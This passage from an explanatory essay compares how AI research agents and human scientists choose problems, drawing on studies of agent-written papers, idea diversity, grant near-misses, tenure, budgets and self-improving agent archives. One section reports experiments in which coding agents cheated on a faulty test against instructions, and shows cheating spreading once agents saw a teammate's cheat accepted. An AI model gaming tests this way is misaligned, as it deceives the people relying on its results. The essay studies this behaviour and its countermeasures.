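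The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, after weak tests on data that it had mostly altered artificially. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist instead of looking for a new approach.

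The agents could get feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and from three outside reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. The reviews listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. A scientist might have responded this way to one bad review but would probably have changed approach after ten.

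So better criticism alone would not have rescued these projects. The reviews changed the wording and the extra experiments but not the projects' direction. It's also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. It rejected two papers that deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejects every paper would have done the same.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach, and so may the author who rated most of the Station agents' proposals as minor. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though that agent found better data. Newer models have since appeared, but Epoch's staff found in November that the best of them still relied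 on first attempts.

### Do many agents make a community?

Developers can run thousands of agents that read and review each other's work. The more differently the agents reason, the more independent their judgements are. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the second and third reviews add nothing, and all three will miss the flaw 40% of the time.

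Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how varied agents' ideas are. They ran five agent systems on five language models each, gave them sets of five related papers from 155 research areas, and collected 219,655 ideas. Every system had instructions to be novel, and all but one could search for more papers. To compare ideas, they converted each idea's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between the lists.

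| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords next year that they covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were less varied than human papers and stayed closer to the starting papers. Combining different models increased variety only a little, as ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average. The system in which several agents play different roles and debate produced slightly less variety (0.541) than a model that answered once, without searching or revising (0.546). GPT-5.4 had the least variety of the five models, and the other four were all fairly small open models.

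Of the ideas, 90.4% used a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. Many human papers also refine an existing question, so 10.5% may not be unusually low. Still, it suggests that a large group of agents would mostly supply new ways of answering questions that people had already asked.

Part of the difference may arise because every batch of agents began from the same five papers, while scientists in a field have read different things, trained under different advisors and failed at different experiments. This variety is an advantage of a human community, and developers could try to copy it by giving agents different histories. Assigning several agents to the same task isn't enough to produce it. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on improving a language model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same collection of data as their main source,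 though none had run a controlled comparison with another collection, and the team's attempts to diversify failed.

### Cheating that spreads

Communities also pass on bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. They could still submit honest code or report the fault.

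Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could see a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing a cheat accepted showed agents that the system would allow it. In one experiment, telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, even with no example to copy.

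Rejection was a weaker signal. In another experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. The reviewer was right to reject the cheats, but other agents could still see in the record a method that passed the test. A shared library of rejected research proposals might have the same effect on agents, although nobody seems to have tested that.

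Explaining what was wrong worked better. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When honest agents pointed out the faulty test and the rule against cheating, the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. But in a separate experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Such warnings are similar to a good referee's comments, and they worked best before the community had rewarded the bad work.

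One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so the problem isn't inevitable. The experiments used only programming tasks, most of which contained a cheat that Vaid had planted, and none of the agents were choosing a research problem. Still, the experiments show how agents can learn from a shared record what the group rewards instead of what it needs.

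### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that agents need a research community of their own. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The AI systems did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

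These problems are clearly significant. An AI system that settles one has produced a result mathematicians had wanted for years, regardless of how it would score on a test of taste. It must also have made good choices while working on the problem, because a long proof involves deciding which intermediate claims to try and which to abandon.

People, however, chose the problem itself. A ranking by mentions reflects what thousands of mathematicians considered worth writing about, often over decades, so an agent that works down the list is borrowing their judgement. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes a similar benchmark, which tests models on unsolved problems considered meaningful. Borrowing is a good strategy, and human mathematicians do it too. It suits mathematics unusually well because a program can check a formal proof without a referee. Tang and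 Yang found the agents' ideas less varied than human papers in every one of twelve fields except mathematics.

The supply of famous problems is limited. At the rate of the past six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months, although they may well be harder. There are plenty of problems below the top 100, but the further down the list an agent goes, the fewer people have vouched for each one. New problems take time to become famous because mathematicians have to find out what else would follow from an answer.

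Other sciences also have lists of important questions, but usually no quick way to check an answer. Soil ecologists, for example, would probably put drought recovery on any such list. An agent could rely on their judgement to choose that problem today, but it would have to wait for a drought to check its answer.

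## What a bad choice costs a scientist's career

A scientist whose project depends on a drought may lose their job before one arrives if they have nothing to publish in the meantime. The research community enforces its judgements through jobs, grants and reputation, which can improve a field's choice of problems in two ways. Some scientists learn from a failed project or a lost grant and choose better next time. Others leave research, and if they were worse at choosing problems than those who stay, the field's average improves even if no individual scientist has learned to choose better.

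### How an average can rise by removal alone

Suppose a field has 200 scientists (the figures are invented). Half of them pick a good problem 60% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so the average is 45%. Each scientist does one project, and those who picked a bad problem lose their jobs. That leaves 60 of the better choosers and 30 of the worse ones, with an average of 50%. After a second round, 36 and 9 remain, and the average has risen to 54% even though nobody has changed how they choose.

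This is a wasteful way to gain nine points. The field has lost 64 of its 100 better choosers, because even they pick a bad problem 40% of the time. Most of the gain also disappears once the field fills the 155 vacancies. If it hires newcomers in the original proportions, the average drops back to 47% unless they learn something from the survivors.

So comparing beginners with established scientists can't show whether experience improves judgement. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time and record who leaves. In Sinatra and colleagues' study, *Q* stayed steady for most physicists with long careers. This could be because poor choosers left and those who stayed didn't learn to choose better, though other explanations are possible.

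Removal can also select scientists for caution rather than ability. Suppose 100 scientists choose problems like the temperature survey, which give a publishable result 95% of the time, and 100 equally able scientists choose problems like drought recovery, which give one 40% of the time. If everyone without a result has to leave, about 95 cautious scientists and 40 ambitious ones remain. The cautious share rises from 50% to about 70%, and a student in the department would conclude that successful people pick safe problems.

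### What safe and risky problems earn

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, estimated the rewards of different research choices in biomedical chemistry. (Jacob Foster, the sociologist, is not the Foster of *AI Research Preference Models*.) They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article mentioned both. An article can repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical, which they call a jump.

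From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in published work were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed over the period, even though untried links between known chemicals outnumbered tried ones 22 to 1 in 1983 and 188 to 1 by 2008. Most untried links are probably worthless, but the researchers argue that scientists were still not taking full advantage of them.

Riskier articles earned more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The third column of the table gives the success rate each strategy would need to earn as many citations per project as repeating, assuming that 90% of repeat projects led to a publication (an invented figure).

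| Strategy | Average citations per article | Success rate needed to match repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 90% |
| New link | 11.00 | 69% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how often risky projects fail, because their data leave out projects that never led to a publication. Their categories are also crude, since an article that mentions two familiar chemicals together may still address an important new question about them.

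If the conclusion is right, some scientists take more risk than citations alone would justify. Prizes may explain this. Articles by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical articles did. But lists of winners leave out the scientists who took the same risks and failed, which is a reason for young scientists to be careful about copying the winners.

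The calculation also assumes that a scientist wants the highest average number of citations, but a scientist on a short contract can't choose on that basis. Suppose the temperature survey would get 8 citations if it worked and drought recovery would get 30. With the success rates from the earlier example, the survey has an expected value of 7.6 citations and drought recovery 12. But if the scientist needs one publication to keep the job, the survey gives a 95% chance of staying and drought recovery only 40%. It is therefore sensible for the scientist to choose the survey, even though the field would be better off with the drought recovery project.

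### Narrowly missing a grant

The best evidence that a setback can change scientists, and not just remove them from science, comes from comparing similar scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) used every application between 1990 and 2005 for the R01, a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. They selected scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose proposals scored just above or just below the funding line. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ detectably on any characteristic the researchers measured.

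The table compares how the near misses and the near winners fared afterwards. Every row except the first covers only scientists who later applied for or received NIH money.

| Outcome | Near misses compared with near winners |
|---|---|
| Scientists still active in the NIH system after a year | 11.2% fewer |
| NIH funding, years 1–5 | $0.27 million less per person |
| NIH funding, years 6–10 | No significant difference |
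| Number of papers over ten years | About the same |
| Share of papers among the top 5% by citations, years 1–5 | 16.1%, against 13.3% |
| Average citations per paper | 18.8% more in years 1–5, 11% more in years 6–10 |

A second analysis, which adjusted for the proposals' scores and for decisions that didn't follow the line, also found that a near miss led to better-cited work. But both of its main results were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.041 and 0.046).

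The pattern could arise if the near miss drove out the weaker scientists. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed near winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, which raised the near winners' average as much as such a removal plausibly could. The near misses still did better. Complacency among the near winners alone doesn't explain the result either, because the near misses also caught up with a third group, whose scores had been well above the line and whose earlier records had been clearly stronger.

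So the people who stayed seem to have improved, but probably not by choosing different problems. The researchers checked whether the near misses had turned to more novel work, changed research direction, found better collaborators or moved to another institution. None of these explained the gap, alone or together. The near misses did tend slightly to move into fashionable topics, but accounting for this did not shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or determination may explain it.

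That would make sense, because scientists learn almost nothing about a problem from a near miss. The losing proposals were about as good as the winning ones, so the losers faced a different consequence but had no more reason than the winners to doubt their questions. The study is therefore good evidence that a setback can change how scientists work, but weak evidence that it improves their research taste.

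In the second analysis, one near miss also added 12.6% to the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for the next ten years. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in young scientists' way, since only those who survive a setback can benefit from it.

### Moving away from one's earlier work

Scientists who realise that they chose a poor problem may have to leave the area, which can also set them back. Hill and colleagues measured how far each new work departs from its author's previous research and found that impact declines as that distance grows, which they call the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of their preprint praised the data but thought the researchers had underexplored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the decline, such as rewards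 that take longer to arrive and changes in what journals prefer.

If scientists who move to a new area are penalized because they lack the training and do worse work, the penalty helps scientists judge which problems are feasible for them. But if it arises because readers and reviewers undervalue outsiders, scientists learn to stay in their area even when it is exhausted.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty in doctoral admissions for applicants from another discipline, who have no established reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the penalty. That looks like bias against outsiders, though such a letter may also be a sign that the applicant is better prepared. But the students admitted from another discipline were also less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce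 exceptional work, so the committees' doubts had some basis.

By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' earlier and later papers and found that those who changed direction most also improved their impact most. Both findings could be true, because the first papers in a new area might do badly even if later ones do well. Scientists whose early work did badly also have more reason to move and more room to improve, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. Neither result shows whether the new problems were better than the old ones.

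### When failure costs less

If the threat of losing their jobs pushes scientists towards safe problems, they should take more risks once that threat is gone. In the United States, tenure gives professors a permanent job after a trial period of several years, and those who don't get it usually have to leave. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines from five years before they got tenure to five years after.

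Publication rates rose steeply and usually peaked just before tenure. After tenure, they stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. About two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, while nearly all kept at least one old topic. Their papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways, but a smaller share were among the top 5% most cited.

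This fits the idea that the threat had been discouraging riskier work. But the papers' novelty increased gradually, without the clear break at tenure seen in publication rates, so part of the change may come from scientists growing older or better known. The study also leaves out scientists who failed to get tenure, some of whom may have taken their risks too early.

Tenure may also affect when scientists publish their most cited paper. These professors tended to publish theirs before tenure. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, it was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers, as Sinatra and colleagues had found. The pressure before tenure may make people concentrate on their best ideas, or it may make them choose work that gathers citations quickly. We can't tell which from citation counts, because the most novel papers tend to be cited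 late.

Tripodi and colleagues found that among professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic did better than papers that continued an old one. The old topics may have been running out, in which case some professors had probably stayed with them too long.

A funder can also make failure less damaging to a scientist's career without offering permanent jobs. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Institute, a private American funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives scientists wide freedom. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and were harder to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research changed direction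 in ways that suggest they were exploring more.

The institute chooses its scientists for their promise, which matching on past achievements may not fully capture. Its scientists also get tolerance, freedom and a longer horizon together, so the comparison can't show which one helps. Still, the result is consistent with Shibayama's finding that doctoral students with more autonomy did worse at first and better later.

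This finding is consistent with the near-miss study, where a setback improved later work, because the scientists who improved had stayed in research and, on average, caught up in funding within ten years. In both studies, people did well when they could fail and carry on, so neither supports a system in which one bad choice ends a career.

### Who pays for an agent's bad choice

Scientists risk years of their careers on a problem, so they have a strong reason to ask beforehand whether the answer will matter. That risk also makes safe projects like the temperature survey attractive. A research agent has no career, so it has neither this reason for care nor the pressure to play safe.

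An agent's owners bear the consequences of its mistakes, and at leading AI companies people still seem to make the important choices. In May 2026, METR found no evidence that any of the four companies it assessed relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets, though this doesn't prove that none did. Agents might also influence an agenda informally, for example by drafting the options a manager picks from, and the companies have released stronger models since then. But if people make the choices, any correction that follows a wasted budget goes to them rather than to the agents.

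A company that owns many AI agents can take more risk than a scientist. Suppose it runs 100 agents on 100 separate problems as risky as drought recovery, each with a 40% chance of success. It can expect about 40 successes, and the chance of fewer than 30 is under 2%. The company can therefore choose the problems with the highest expected value, which a scientist with one contract and one project cannot do. This works only if the failures are independent, and copies of one model may all fail for the same reason.

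A developer could give agents something like a career by making each agent's next budget depend on its last result. This would encourage them to choose carefully, but also to choose the temperature survey. It would be better to judge an agent over many projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute judges scientists over many years.

### Working within a budget

The simplest cost agents now face is spending from a limited computing budget. *Épi* (2026), by Huang, Xu and colleagues, describes a research agent of the same name and Épi-turbo, its low-cost version for designing algorithms. Épi-turbo's instructions state that every call to the model costs money, even one that only checks on a running job. The system reserves the maximum price of each call in advance and ends the work when further sessions stop improving the best score.

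Huang and colleagues compared it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 30 tasks such as vehicle routing and production planning. Both used the same model and had a $20 budget per task. The score rewarded good solutions and fast programs.

| | Épi-turbo | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 53.96 | 51.21 |
| Average cost per task | $7.30 | $11.35 |
| Median research time per task | 22 minutes | 37 minutes |
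| Problem instances with the better solution (40 of 119 tied) | 18 | 61 |

Épi-turbo was cheaper and scored higher, but mostly because its programs ran faster. Codex found the better solution more than three times as often. The cost warnings may have led Épi-turbo to stop at an answer that was good enough, as a scientist near the end of a contract might. But the warnings may have had little effect, since Épi-turbo was also told explicitly that the score rewarded speed, and the two systems differed in other ways. Each system attempted each task only once.

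Within a task, a budget can change what an agent does next if the agent knows what things cost and how much money is left. But an agent that wastes $20 on one task gets another $20 for the next, and it has no reason to choose differently unless something records the waste.

### Records that outlast a project

The full version of Épi keeps such records. It works in campaigns, each a complete investigation that may last many model sessions. When it abandons an approach, it saves the code and records the reason. It also stores useful lessons and dead ends in long-term memory and retrieves the relevant ones in later sessions and campaigns. A different model reviews its progress, and later sessions can consult that review.

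The model's weights stay fixed, so Épi improves only by reading its own notes. This still corrects its mistakes if the notes change what it tries, and the same agent continues rather than being replaced. Within a few days, Épi set 120 records in mathematics and optimisation. One made the known range of a constant about 84 times narrower. The constant describes how many ways queens can stand on a large chessboard without attacking each other. These results show that the whole system works well, but not how much of its success comes from remembering dead ends.

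Funders and employers use a scientist's reputation to decide whether to give them another chance, whereas Épi's memory is for its own use. A long list of dead ends doesn't reduce Épi's next budget, so it has no reason to hide them. Scientists often leave failures out of their papers, though an honest record of them could be valuable to scientists too.

Notes like these could still make an agent too cautious if it never retried a method that once failed under different conditions. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by recording the conditions and evidence behind each lesson and keeping abandoned work so Épi can return to it.

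The notes contain little about problem choice, however, because a human curator supplies each question. Épi can learn that a method didn't work, but it gets no feedback on whether the question was worth the effort. Before each campaign, the developers set how large an improvement must be to count, which is the closest the system comes to measuring importance. Of the 120 records, 97 concern packing shapes into a container. For one of them, Épi fitted 34 pentagons into a triangle whose sides were 0.0445% shorter than in the best published arrangement. The record is genuine, and a scientist whose job depended on the number of records would have good reason to keep working on packing problems.

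### Replacing the agent

An AI agent comes closest to losing a job when its developer discards it and keeps a better version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents in this way, though it discards fewer of them than one might expect. The system starts with one agent built around a fixed language model. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent agent from an archive. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, decides what feature to add next, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks.

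The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents that still work therefore remain, and each keeps some chance of becoming a parent. The chance is higher for agents with good scores and lower for those that already have many working offspring. A simplified version of the rule would divide each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has three offspring would get 10, and one that scores 25% and has no offspring would get 25, so the system would pick the weaker agent two and a half times as often.

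This tolerance seems to help. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that deleted every agent worse than its parent would have ended that line at round 4. In a comparison run that always built on the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder, and the results were worse. A run takes about two weeks and is expensive, so the comparison rests on few runs.

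No single agent in the archive learns from a bad choice, because its code never changes after it is created. But the line of agents improves, because each new agent inherits its parent's code with a change based on the parent's failures. The invented field of 200 scientists, by contrast, changed only through removal, and nothing passed from those who left to those who stayed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later version of the system that also keeps a shared pool of informative failed tasks beside the archive.

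Deciding which feature to add is a small case of choosing a problem, and the system corrects bad choices only indirectly. It rewards an agent for solving programming tasks, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at improving its own code. But an agent could be good at the tasks and poor at deciding what to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Ma and colleagues judged mentors similarly, by what their students went on to achieve.

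People still write the rule for choosing which agents get to continue, and the original system can't change it. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite how they modify themselves, but the main experiments keep a handcrafted rule for choosing parents. Only a preliminary experiment lets the system try to improve that rule. The rule does roughly what a funding agency does for scientists, and every version described here depends on scores from tasks that people picked.
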